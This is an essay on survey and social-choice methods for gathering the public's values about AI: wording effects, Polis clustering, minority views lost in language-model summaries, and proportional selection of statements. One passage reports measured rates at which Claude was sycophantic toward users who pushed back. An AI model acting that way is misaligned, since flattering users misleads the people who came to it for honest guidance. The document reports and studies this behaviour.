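A list reminds people of things they care about but wouldn't have thought of in the few seconds a survey allows. Krosnick and Presser describe answering a question as four steps: working out what it means, searching memory, forming a judgement, and turning that judgement into a response. Many respondents take shortcuts, answering an open question with the first acceptable thing that comes to mind or picking the first acceptable option from a list.

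Respondents also use the options to work out what kind of answer the researcher wants. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, far fewer people named crime as the nation's most important problem when asked an open question than chose "crime and violence" from a list. Krosnick and Presser suggest that people thought of crime as a local problem until they saw it listed with national problems.

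The name of an option can matter as much as whether it is listed. In January 2002, Pew asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which is only one part of foreign policy, 52% chose it and 33% chose domestic policy (Pew Research Center). An AI survey could easily produce the same effect by offering "protecting children" instead of "safety".

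Some people will also pick an answer on a subject they have never thought about. Kalton and Schuman describe two experiments that asked about proposed laws hardly anyone would have known. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion anyway, but 10% or fewer did when the question offered "no opinion". A list can therefore add values that people don't really hold, as well as recover ones they forgot to mention. Some respondents who chose "somewhat worried" in Anthropic's Public Record may have been considering a harm for the first time.

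### What open questions leave out

Defenders of lists can reply that answers to open questions are incomplete too, because people leave out what they take for granted or find hard to put into words. A parent asked what prepares children for life might say "a good education" and assume that this includes learning to think. Surely more people valued thinking for oneself than the 4.6% who mentioned it.

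Schuman and Presser found some indirect support for this reply. When a well-made list and an open question gave different results, the list sometimes classified people more accurately and better showed how their values related to other characteristics.

Open questions also take more effort, so more people skip them. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that a median of 18% of respondents didn't answer questions that asked for several sentences, compared with 13% for questions that asked for a word or phrase. PRISM asked for two to five sentences. If a survey lets people skip such a question, those who dislike writing will have less influence on the list of values.

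However, an experiment in Geer (1991), *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that open answers on balance reflect people's important concerns. Asking for privacy without a prompt is good evidence that somebody cares about it, though not mentioning it is only weak evidence that they don't.

Schuman and Presser reached a similar compromise in their book on these experiments. They found no strong evidence that open questions are better, but thought that eliminating them entirely "would be a serious mistake" (quoted by Rosenfeld Media). They also warned that the phrasing of an open question can restrict the answers in ways its author didn't intend. They advised comparing open and closed versions of any new question about values, because they saw no other way to discover such restrictions (quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*).

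### The PRISM question and its echo

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that PRISM respondents often repeated the question's own contrast between professional help and storytelling. They don't say how many people did so.

Those answers were coded as customisation, which 12% requested, but that code also covers people who wanted a model to adapt to them personally. PRISM also asked everyone the same question, so it has no comparison group that saw a different example or no example.

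This matters for one of the study's main conclusions, that people distinguish between contexts in ways that a choice between two answers can't capture, because the question's wording encouraged them to do so. But some respondents set conditions that went beyond the question's example of storytelling. One didn't want abusive language "unless expressly requested", and others wanted different rules for children. These answers are better evidence for the conclusion than answers that repeated the example.

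Other words in the question may also have influenced the answers. It asked for principles that the model "will always try to follow" and traits it should "consistently exhibit". Respondents who wanted factual answers often wrote "always" or "every time". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that these respondents may have been frustrated by AI's factual errors, but the respondents may simply have been repeating the question's wording.

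The researchers were also surprised that 22% asked for politeness, since most models were already polite. They suggest that the wish is common enough to come up even in a quick answer. Another possible explanation is that the question asked for "personality traits", and politeness is one of the first that people might think of. The question also invited people to name behaviour they didn't want, which probably increased the number of rejections.

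Researchers could test fairly cheaply how much respondents echo the question's example by giving half of a new sample the original question and the other half a version without the example. With 1,500 people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points in a code that 12% of people mention, so a fall in customisation from 12% to 6% without the example would be clear. A third version could instead contrast answers for children with answers for adults, to see whether respondents repeat whichever example they get.

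### A choice between victims

Researchers can also exclude a value by offering only options that conflict with it. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues collected tens of millions of decisions about self-driving cars with failed brakes. In each scenario, the car would kill one of two groups, and participants chose which. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, fitness and social status. Participants tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

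Participants in the Moral Machine experiment had no way to say that a self-driving car should ignore age or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray added an option to treat the lives equally. Large majorities chose it, whether the potential victims differed in age, sex or status. Much of the apparent support for unequal treatment therefore depended on leaving that option out.

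The original forced-choice format can still detect indifference. Someone who doesn't care about the victims' sex can decide on other grounds, and over many decisions the estimated preference for one sex should be close to zero. The format can also reveal which way people lean when they can't avoid choosing. But a person may lean slightly towards saving the young and still oppose a law or a car that does so systematically, and the Moral Machine's format couldn't separate these two views. The option to treat people equally has its own bias, because it sounds respectable and lets people avoid a difficult decision.

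In older survey experiments described by Kalton and Schuman, explicitly offering a neutral answer increased the share of people who gave it by 10 to 20 per cent in one series and by 15 to 49 per cent in another. In the first series, the neutral answer drew proportionately from both sides, so the balance between them stayed the same. But in two of the three comparable experiments in the second series, the balance changed. Researchers therefore can't assume that they can infer the effect of a missing option from the answers to the options they listed.

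The same problem affects training data for chatbots. Choosing between two answers doesn't let a person say that both are unacceptable, or that the better one is still too long. A developer can add a "both are bad" button or a comment box, but the experiments with an "other" option suggest that many people will probably stick to the main options.

### Ranking, rating and agreeing

Whether a survey asks for one choice or several can change how the answers rank. In Pew's 2008 survey, 8% of voters named terrorism as the most important issue and 6% named energy policy. When Pew added the same voters' second choices, energy led by 22% to 18% (Pew Research Center). Energy was evidently more often a second concern than the main one. Each person chose three hopes in Anthropic's Public Record, so the order of hopes there may also differ from the order of people's first choices.

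Asking people to rate issues can produce a different order from asking them to name the most important one. Before the 2012 election, the health policy organisation KFF asked voters to do both. The economy came first in both formats. Foreign policy came third when voters named issues themselves, at 18%, but seventh of nine when KFF ranked listed issues by their ratings (KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*). Putting an issue on a list therefore doesn't always improve its position. However, KFF changed two things at once, because the closed version both listed the issues and asked for ratings.

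AI researchers have found similar differences in feedback on chatbot answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover compared ratings of single answers with choices between pairs of answers. The two formats implied different preferences more than half the time. Models trained on comparisons also had an advantage when people evaluated them by comparison, but not when people rated one answer at a time. The models are now far out of date, but the inconsistency between formats also appeared in human judgements, so better models won't necessarily remove it.

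Even the layout of the screen can affect labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned people to five versions of a tweet-labelling task. The versions differed in details such as whether the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen or on separate screens. The shares of tweets labelled hateful or offensive varied considerably between versions, and so did the behaviour of small models trained on the labels. The experiment didn't cover judgements of whether an answer is respectful, but these seem at least as subjective.

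Votes on statements have a different weakness, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Schuman and Presser asked some respondents whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. They found that 59.6% agreed with the first statement, but only 43.2% disagreed with the second (Kalton and Schuman). The two figures should have been equal if wording made no difference.

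If the bias was equally strong for both statements, it added about eight points to agreement with each and took about eight from disagreement. If Collective Constitutional AI had a bias of the same size, correcting for it would reduce the median statement's margin of agreement from 75 points to about 59, which is still broad agreement. A bias that affected all the statements equally also wouldn't change which ones made the final list, because the researchers chose them by rank.

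The bias could matter more for comparisons between groups. Pew Research Center notes that less educated and less informed people are more likely to agree with such statements, especially when an interviewer is present. Pew recommends asking people to choose between two opposing statements instead. Organisers of an online vote could also include a few pairs of opposing statements and count how many participants agree with both statements in a pair.

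### What an interviewer asks next

An interviewer can make up for a short first answer by asking for more. In research on health surveys, Charles Cannell and his colleagues had human interviewers ask people to think carefully and to promise to answer accurately. The interviewers also commented on how people were answering, and could suggest, for example, that someone who replied too quickly think about the question again. Together, these techniques increased the number of items in answers to open questions by about a fifth (Kalton and Schuman).

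Even adding words without new content led people to report more. Some people heard only a short question about their health problems in the past year, while others heard the same question after an introduction that named the topic and mentioned that everyone in the survey got this question. Those who heard the longer version reported more relevant health problems, perhaps because they had more time to think or took the question more seriously.

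These results suggest that follow-up questions from an AI interviewer can recover values that people would leave out of a brief answer. But Cannell's interviewers chose from prepared comments, mostly about how carefully a person was answering, while Anthropic Interviewer wrote its own follow-ups about the content, such as what greater productivity would make possible. A question like that can bring out a deeper value, or it can suggest to people which kind of answer the interviewer is looking for.

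Earlier questions can influence how people answer later ones, even when nobody comments on the answers. In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country. The figure was 88% among those who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance (Pew Research Center). Pew also finds that people are much more likely to mention a topic in an open answer if earlier closed questions raised it, so it usually puts open questions about national problems near the beginning. An AI interviewer that chooses its own follow-ups gives each person a different set of earlier questions.

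A company could test this by randomly giving its interviewer one of two sets of instructions in each interview. One set would have it ask only "Is there anything else?", while the other would have it ask why each wish matters to the person. If family came up much more often with the second set, the company would know that its follow-ups had contributed to the result, but it couldn't tell from the difference alone whether those follow-ups had uncovered a value or suggested one.

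### Which effects matter for AI values

Many changes to a question make little difference. In four experiments described by Kalton and Schuman, the first option an interviewer read out gained around two per cent, if anything. Adding "or oppose" to a question that asks whether people favour something also has small effects. An AI developer can randomise the order of options and has little reason to worry about such minor edits.

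Effects are much larger when a change gives people something new to consider. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when Pew added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. People would probably also answer differently about whether AI should refuse dangerous requests if the question mentioned that the AI would then refuse some harmless ones too. Adding an option to a list also has a large effect, making a difference of 20 points or more for the economy, 38 for accomplishment at work and 57 for children's independent thinking.

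Most of this evidence comes from American surveys about politics, work and family, some of them more than 40 years old, so the effects may differ in size for questions about AI. They may be larger, because Krosnick and Presser think people are more likely to take shortcuts when a question is difficult and they have no ready-made opinion. Many people have spent years thinking about what they want from a job but have never considered how an AI should handle a religious question. Regular AI users may have firmer views, so the wording could also distort comparisons between them and other people.

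We therefore do not know how much PRISM's example changed its results, or how many people would have chosen privacy or the environment if PRISM had listed them. This does not mean that developers can get any list they like. The economy came first in both 2008 and 2012 regardless of the wording, and truthfulness leads the PRISM table by enough that a modest change to the question would probably not displace it. The order of the values between 18% and 23% could change much more easily.

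Schuman faced such a dispute when the Michigan Society for Medical Research wanted a survey on the use of pound animals in experiments and planned to use the results to influence legislation. He agreed only on condition that an opponent of the practice helped write the questions. The two sides agreed on the wording of all but two questions, and for those Schuman gave each side's version to part of the sample. The choice of wording made little difference on one question but clearly changed the results on the other, and the two sides had to decide how to interpret and report them. An AI company could also write its questions with a critic, and publish both figures wherever the wording changed the results.

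## Do clustering and summarising lose minority views?

Every list of values is shorter than the answers behind it. Defenders of grouping think this loses very little if, for example, 80 people ask for sourced claims in 80 different ways and the list has one entry with a count of 80. Critics think grouping removes rare values, because a value that three people mention will probably be absorbed into a larger group or dropped. Researchers can lose a rare view when they group people, summarise text or select statements, and the evidence differs for each.

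### Guessing votes that nobody cast

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* reports that participants in the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing on Polis submitted 197 statements but voted on an average of only 10.57 each, or about 5%. If Polis had picked the statements at random, two participants would both have voted on only about 0.6 statements on average (10.57² / 197), so software that ignored missing votes would have almost nothing to compare them on. Shorter lists reduce this problem. In the conversations Gelauff analysed, the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements when the list was short enough to finish, but on only 15% in open-ended conversations.

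Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, which can pull members of a minority towards the majority. Suppose 20 people agree with all of 28 statements and 80 disagree with all of them. If agreeing counts as 1 and disagreeing as −1, the average vote on each statement is −0.6. A newcomer who shares the minority's view votes on seven statements and leaves. The software fills in −0.6 for the other 21, even though the newcomer agrees with them.

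A person's position on the map's main axis is proportional to the sum of the differences between their votes and the average votes. The halfway point between the two groups is 16.8, and anyone below it is grouped with the majority.

| Person | Position | Group |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 | 28 × 1.6 = 44.8 | Minority |
| One of the 80 | 28 × (−0.4) = −11.2 | Majority |
| Newcomer who agrees with all seven, uncorrected | 7 × 1.6 = 11.2 | Majority |
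| The same newcomer after Polis's correction for few votes | 11.2 × 2 = 22.4 | Minority |
| Newcomer who agrees with four and passes on three, corrected | 8.2 × 2 = 16.4 | Majority |

The correction places a newcomer who agrees with everything in the minority group, but one who passes on three statements still ends up in the majority. Someone who voted on all 28 statements in the same proportions as this second newcomer would be at 32.8, well inside the minority group. The second newcomer joins the majority only because they saw a quarter of the statements and the correction doubles their position instead of quadrupling it.

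Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects on democratic grounds to filling in missing votes, because this attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. He also notes that principal components analysis was not designed for yes-or-no votes, and that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their group because it minimises the total squared distance across all participants. Researchers have developed clustering methods with fairer objectives. More sophisticated predictions of missing votes might place people more accurately, but they would still assign people opinions they had not expressed.

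Unpopular statements also collect fewer votes. When Polis chooses which statement to show next, one with ten agree votes gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagree votes, if both separate the groups to the same degree. With 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. A statement that the first few voters dislike may therefore never reach the people who would support it, although Polis partly compensates by favouring statements that separate the groups. Gelauff found that a software bug gave all statements equal weight from March 2025 to July 2026, so minority statements probably had a fairer chance of being shown during that period.

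### How stable the groups are

The number of groups can affect whether a minority has any influence. Suppose 100 people form groups of 60, 30 and 10, and everyone except the ten accepts a statement. The statement's group-aware consensus is about 0.08, so the ten can block it. If the software merges the ten with the 30, the same votes give about 0.73, just above the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI, and the ten can no longer block the statement.

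To check the group counts Polis reported, Gelauff recalculated them from the final votes of 112 conversations. He kept Polis's limit of two to five groups but removed the influence of its earlier calculations. The new count matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Polis had reported four or five groups in 8% of conversations, while the recalculation found that many in 24%.

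Polis may therefore often merge groups that the final votes would separate. Gelauff doesn't treat either number as more correct, and choosing the right number of clusters is difficult with any method. The order in which votes arrived seems to affect the result more than chance does, since different random starting points gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases.

These figures compare only the number of groups. Two calculations could both find three groups yet put many people in different ones. Organisers could check this by deleting a random tenth of the votes and regrouping everyone, repeating this several times, and publishing the share of people who change groups. If most of those people come from one small group, its reported opinions deserve little confidence.

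### What language models leave out of summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the most direct test of summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five language models summarise samples of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scored summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

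To study minority opinions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority opinions by asking people whether their opinion differed from most Americans', and separately by using software to find texts unusual for their side or topic. Both kinds of minority opinion scored lower than the rest.

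| How the researchers identified the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People said their opinion was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the text unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the software-identified minorities differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps weren't due to group size. The gaps were fairly small, though. Scores run from 0 to 1, and one point on the raters' five-point scale corresponds to 0.125, so the largest gap is about 0.6 of a point and the smallest is less than 0.2.

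A developer can't tell from an average gap whether summaries covered every minority opinion slightly less well or left a few out completely. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, though this was much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model. The judge might miss an unusual opinion even when the summary includes it, which would produce a gap by itself.

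The groups identified by the two definitions of a minority overlapped by less than 10%. Some people who thought their opinion was unusual had only written that they weren't sure about tariffs. The software identified someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and someone who thought tariffs could restart conversations about race. A summary can reasonably omit the kombucha. A request to respect a religious practice might be just as rare but matter far more to the person making it, yet the score counts both omissions the same.

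The models' summaries scored higher with more opinions to work from, until the scores levelled off at about 100 opinions. A developer with 80,000 answers might therefore summarise them in batches of 100 and then combine the summaries. But a view held by 1% of people would appear about once per batch, and each summary could drop it as an oddity, so the final text might omit something 800 people said. Counting codes across all the answers before summarising would avoid this.

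Models can also favour some kinds of argument over others. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed US government rules with real ones. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% drew on experience. In the real comments, companies mostly raised costs, law firms questioned legal authority, and unions raised safety, so an agency needed comments from all of these groups to hear every concern. *DOCKET* didn't test how models summarise comments, but a summariser with the same leanings would probably cut a nurse's or a parent's story before it cut a point about deadlines.

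Some summaries leave minority positions out of the conclusion by design. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), the researchers prompt a model to count the opinions for and against a proposal and to write a consensus in favour if more than half agree. They also prompt it to include substantive arguments from all valid opinions. If 51 opinions favour a proposal and 49 oppose it, a model that follows the prompt will write a consensus in favour but should still include the opponents' reasons. A model could report the majority's position correctly and still leave out the opponents' best argument, so it is worth measuring separately whether those reasons appear.

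### Ten places for a hundred people

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers a way to protect minorities when researchers select statements. A list of k statements chosen for n people satisfies *justified representation* if, whenever at least n/k people all approve the same statement, at least one of them approves something on the list. With 100 people and ten places on the list, this protects any ten people who approve the same statement.

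Picking the ten most approved statements can break this rule. Suppose 90 people approve the same ten statements, and the other ten people all approve five others, including one about respecting religious practice. The majority's statements fill all ten places, because each has 90 approvals to the minority's ten.

| List | Majority's statements | Minority's statements | People who approve at least one | Proportional score |
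|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most approved | 10 | 0 | 90 | 263.6 |
| One place for the minority | 9 | 1 | 100 | 264.6 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 100 | 228.3 |

Both of the lower lists satisfy justified representation, although the last one gives a tenth of the people half the places. The proportional score distinguishes between them by counting 1 point for the first listed statement a person approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Removing the majority's tenth statement subtracts 90 × 1/10 = 9 points, while adding the minority's first statement adds 10, so the swap raises the score. A second swap would lose 10 points and add only 5.

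Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, instead aim to maximise the number of people who approve at least one statement on the list. Their method repeatedly adds the statement approved by the most people who don't approve any statement already chosen. In the example, it would pick one majority statement and then one minority statement, and the choice of the other eight would not change the number of people covered. This suits a list meant to show the range of opinion, but a reader could easily think the list shows how common each opinion is.

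Missing votes complicate all of these rules. Suppose six people approve an unlisted statement, five others haven't seen it, and none of the 11 approves anything on the list of ten. If four of the five would approve the statement, the list fails justified representation. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) distinguishes lists that satisfy justified representation whatever the missing votes are from lists that satisfy it only for some possible votes. An organiser could report which kind a published list is.

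In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern and colleagues collect the votes that matter most instead of guessing them. Their method keeps a provisional list of statements, shows new participants statements that might improve it, and swaps one in when the votes suggest this would raise the list's score for proportionality. They prove that with enough voters this method achieves justified representation and stronger guarantees, even if each person votes on few statements. A method that decides in advance which statements each person sees would need an impractical number of voters in the worst case.

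The researchers tested the method on 13 Polis datasets with lists of five, seven and ten statements. Picking the most approved statements fell below their threshold for fair representation in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. Their best method for incomplete votes reached the threshold in 83% of cases with 20 votes per person. A list below the threshold may still be fair, because meeting it is sufficient but not necessary for fair representation. To run the simulation, the researchers filled in missing votes with predictions, which their method is meant to avoid, so the figures partly depend on those predictions.

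A further test used votes from two politically opposed Reddit forums. When the ten most approved comments were chosen, about a quarter of voters approved at most one of them. When a proportional method with full information made the choice instead, fewer than a tenth of voters approved at most one.

Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

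### How a bland statement uses up a minority's place

Justified representation protects minorities much less when some statements have nearly everyone's approval. Suppose the example also included "AI should be polite" and all 100 people approved it. The ten most approved statements would then be the one about politeness and nine of the majority's. This list would satisfy justified representation, because the ten people in the minority approve the politeness statement, but it would contain nothing about religious practice.

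The proportional score doesn't help either. Replacing a majority statement with a minority one would still subtract 9 points, but it would now add only 5, because the new statement would be the second on the list that the minority approves. Halpern and colleagues removed statements with more than 60% approval from their Polis tests because such statements made the guarantees trivial to meet. Collective Constitutional AI had many popular statements, so its list could probably meet the guarantees easily without including any minority's distinctive values.

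*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter rule, *balanced justified representation*. The rule matches each person to one statement and gives each statement about the same number of people, so a bland statement can't represent everybody. It also uses ratings of how well a statement captures a person's view, not just whether the person approves it. With n people and k statements, a list fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating the statements they were matched to below it.

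Their method also lets a language model write new statements, which can include wording that no participant thought of. To choose five statements for 100 people, the method looks for one that 20 people would all rate highly, sets those 20 aside, and repeats with the rest. GPT-4o was poor at finding people who agreed with one another, so the researchers used clustering to suggest groups. The model then wrote a statement for each group and predicted how participants would rate it. A bad cluster therefore produced only a weak candidate, which could be replaced by a statement with higher predicted ratings.

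The researchers tried this on abortion policy with 100 Americans, then asked another 100 to rate the resulting statements. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one supported legal abortion in cases of hardship while expressing discomfort with it. After the researchers matched each rater to a statement, 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For five statements GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, the figure was 78. The researchers chose the matches that gave the highest ratings, which inflates both figures, and the difference of six people is small.

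They couldn't tell whether their list met their own rule, because that would require comparing the list with every possible statement. Among the statements they tested, the largest dissatisfied group was five people, who preferred a statement calling for abortion to be criminalised in all cases. The rule protects only groups of 20 or more, so the list could have left this view out and still met it. A list would need 20 statements to protect a group of five, and 100 to protect one person.

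### Guarantees when the model makes mistakes

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls generative social choice the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. But the original proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show how errors weaken the guarantee. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the support that the best ones would, a group must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large for the guarantee to cover it. In the example with ten places, that means 13 people instead of ten.

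They also limit the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. A summary that gives each opinion a sentence of equal length satisfies ordinary justified representation, but it makes the two opinions look equally common. Under the balanced rule, the majority's opinion gets nine-tenths of the words.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They checked how often an alternative statement would reveal a group that the summary had treated unfairly.

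| Method | Birth control, even spread of ratings | Birth control, uneven spread | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 19% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| One statement per cluster | 30% | 23% | 17% | 37% |
| A single prompt with all the texts | 65% | 36% | 39% | 13% |

Clustering was fairer than a single prompt on the drug reviews but much less fair in Bowling Green, so neither is a safe default. PROSE did best throughout, though it also failed some checks. GPT-4o both ran the system and, with a different prompt, supplied the ratings for the checks, so the figures show how well the methods satisfied GPT-4o's predictions of what people would want. The datasets were small, with 80 people in each drug review dataset and 41 in the Bowling Green one. GPT-4o is also out of date, and newer models may predict ratings better.

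### When a minority view should lose

A proportional list can describe public opinion well and still make a bad constitution. Fish and colleagues' five statements on abortion contradict one another, as they should to show what Americans think, but a developer can't train one model to follow all five. A constitution needs principles that most users can accept, which is a good reason to look for broad support, as Collective Constitutional AI did.

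Guarantees based on approval also don't depend on a statement's content or on how strongly other people oppose it. Suppose ten people in 100 want an AI to refuse to help members of another religion. Under justified representation, they have the same claim to a place as ten people who want the AI to respect their prayer times, even if the other 90 are horrified. An organised campaign could also secure a place by recruiting a tenth of the participants.

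These are strong objections to putting every protected statement into a constitution, but weaker objections to reporting them all. A developer can publish a proportional list of what people asked for without adopting everything on it. It might reject the first request because it would harm others, and adopt the second as a conditional rule, such as respecting prayer times when a user mentions them. The conditional rule would have almost no effect on the majority, yet a vote on general principles could easily leave it out.

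Developers choose some losses. Anthropic drops small clusters to protect privacy, OpenAI limits CoVal-core to four criteria per prompt to make it easier to use, and a majority-rule prompt gives the verdict to the larger side. Other losses are accidental. Nobody decides that a cautious minority voter should be grouped with the majority because they saw few statements, or that a summary should cover unusual opinions less well. Counting approvals falls in between, since organisers choose the rule but may not realise that 90 people can take all ten places.

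## How can a missing value be detected?

Researchers can find a coding omission by rereading the answers they have. To find an elicitation omission, a value that no answer mentions, they have to collect new data or at least estimate what they haven't collected. The costs below are rough guesses for a survey the size of PRISM, with 1,500 short answers.

| Method | Omission it can find | Rough cost |
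|---|---|---|
| Rereading the residual category | Coding | A day or two of reading |
| A second, independent codebook | Coding | Another team for a few weeks |
| Planted answers | Coding | A few days of writing and a second run of the whole process |
| Negative cases | Coding | Several days of reading |
| Saturation and Chao2 | Elicitation, if the sample was too small | Very little, once the coding is done |
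| Prediction gaps | Coding, sometimes elicitation | Data on people's choices, and some model training |
| Cognitive interviews | Elicitation | About a dozen interviews of an hour each |
| Respondent checks | Both | Contacting respondents again |
| Asking groups the sample missed | Elicitation | New recruitment, often with translation |
| Comparing instruments | Elicitation, sometimes coding | A second study |

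### Reading what fitted nowhere

An auditor can start with the answers coded as "other". Without consulting the codebook, they summarize what each person wanted in a few words and look for summaries that match. The auditor should also record why each answer was coded as "other". Illegible answers don't indicate a missing value, but three requests about the Sabbath may deserve their own code.

Coded data can reveal a value missing from the codebook only if coders record what they couldn't place. In *Considerations for the Telehealth Systems of Tomorrow*, a study of students' views on remote healthcare, the raters left a comment unrated if it fitted none of the themes, so anyone with the data could find those comments. But a comment that mentions both cost, which has a theme, and modesty, which doesn't, looks fully coded. When an answer can have several codes, researchers should therefore mark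 any part that no code fits as "other", even if the rest has a code.

The audit also misses answers that a coder put in an existing code they don't fit. The auditor can look for these by reading a random sample from each large code. If a sample of 100 answers contains no misfits, their true share is probably below 3%, because at 3% the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.97^100). A code with 10,000 answers could still include nearly 300 people whose answers don't fit.

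### What 98% coverage can hide

Researchers sometimes report the share of answers that fit their categories as evidence that nothing important is missing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to search about 639,000 conversations and found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It sorted these into nine domains taken from earlier research, including health, careers, relationships, parenting and spirituality. The domains covered 98% of the conversations, leaving only about 750 outside them for an auditor to read.

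A single category called "life" would have covered 100% of the conversations, so coverage doesn't show whether conversations in the same category belong together. Someone choosing a vitamin and someone asking about a medication dose both count under health. Anthropic found many high-stakes questions in the legal, parenting, health and financial domains, and some people told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't see or afford a professional. A developer would probably want to handle their questions differently, but couldn't identify them from the nine domains.

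Users can also push back in conversations from any domain. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Sorting conversations by domain did show part of this problem, since sycophancy reached 25% in relationship conversations and 38% in spiritual ones, compared with 9% overall. Anthropic found both patterns because it also classified Claude's behavior and users' reactions.

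Coverage also doesn't account for conversations the classifier had already excluded. If the classifier was wrong about 1% of the 601,000 it excluded, it missed about 6,000 conversations, eight times as many as the nine domains left out. An audit should therefore include a sample of what the researchers discarded before they began coding.

### A second codebook

A second team can build its own codebook from the same answers without seeing the first one. The teams then compare codes, and any code that only one team has is a possible omission from the other's codebook. In the telehealth study, two researchers separately listed the themes in a random subset of answers, then merged their lists. This is good practice, but readers of the merged list can't tell which themes only one researcher had noticed. Publishing both original lists would show this with almost no extra work.

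The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many codes both teams missed. Suppose the first team has 30 codes, the second has 28, and 24 are the same. The second team found 24 of the first team's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the codes that exist, there are 28 / 0.8 = 35 in total. Together the teams found 34 different codes, so they probably both missed one. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

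The estimate assumes that the teams notice values independently. Two researchers from one department, or two runs of one language model, will tend to overlook the same values, which makes the estimate too low. A team from another country or religious tradition would be better, though it would probably also produce more false alarms. Many mismatches will be different names for one idea, or cases where one team used a broad code and the other used three narrow ones. Somebody has to review every mismatch, and a few of the narrow codes may matter.

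### Planted answers

Researchers can also test their process by writing answers that express known rare values and mixing them into the real ones. They then run every step, from cleaning to the final selection, and count how many of the planted values reach the list. If they plant 20 values in three answers each and 12 reach the list, the rate is 60%, though with only 20 values the true rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

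Knowing where the other eight planted answers disappeared is more useful. If two were lost in cleaning, five in clustering and one when somebody picked the top ten, the researchers know to change the clustering first. They must also remove the planted answers before publishing any percentages.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) may contain the closest published test. Its method turns people's choices between AI answers into a short list of principles. The researchers tried it on synthetic choices that followed known principles, and scored it by how accurately a language model could reproduce those choices from the recovered principles. A principle that decides only one choice in a hundred hardly affects that score, so a good score doesn't show that the method recovers rare principles. The test of Anthropic's clustering system on synthetic conversations has the same limitation, since the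 system could reach 94% accuracy overall and still miss the smallest topics.

Planted answers are often too clear. A researcher might write "AI should respect my religious practice", while a real person might mention, halfway through a complaint about calendars, that the assistant keeps booking meetings on Friday afternoons. Adding such a sentence to a real answer would be a harder and fairer test. The method can also produce false alarms, for example if a spam filter removes the planted answers because a language model wrote them. It covers only values that the researchers can already name, and it can show that a process loses 40% of rare values but not which real ones.

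### Looking for answers that contradict the code

A code's definition can fit most of the answers assigned to it but misdescribe a few. Researchers search for these negative cases, which are answers that contradict a code or theme.

In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) analysed interviews with 60 female sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria about how honestly people answer researchers' questions about sex. Their code for religion at first covered statements that religion obliges people to tell the truth. After the first Nigerian interviews, they broadened it to include religion as a barrier to honesty about sex. Under the old definition, a reader would have learned only that faith makes people more truthful.

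PRISM's coders recorded whether people wanted or rejected each value, which captures direct disagreement but would miss someone who generally wants the truth, except on the night after a funeral. To find that person, a researcher could ask a language model for every answer that attaches a condition to truthfulness, then read those answers. Some will be jokes or misreadings. The search also has to start from a claim that answers could contradict, so it is unlikely to find a subject that has no code.

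Guest and colleagues quote a guideline that recommends six to eight interviews for a uniform group and 12 to 20 for finding disconfirming evidence, but they point out that the guideline came without supporting evidence.

### When new interviews stop adding codes

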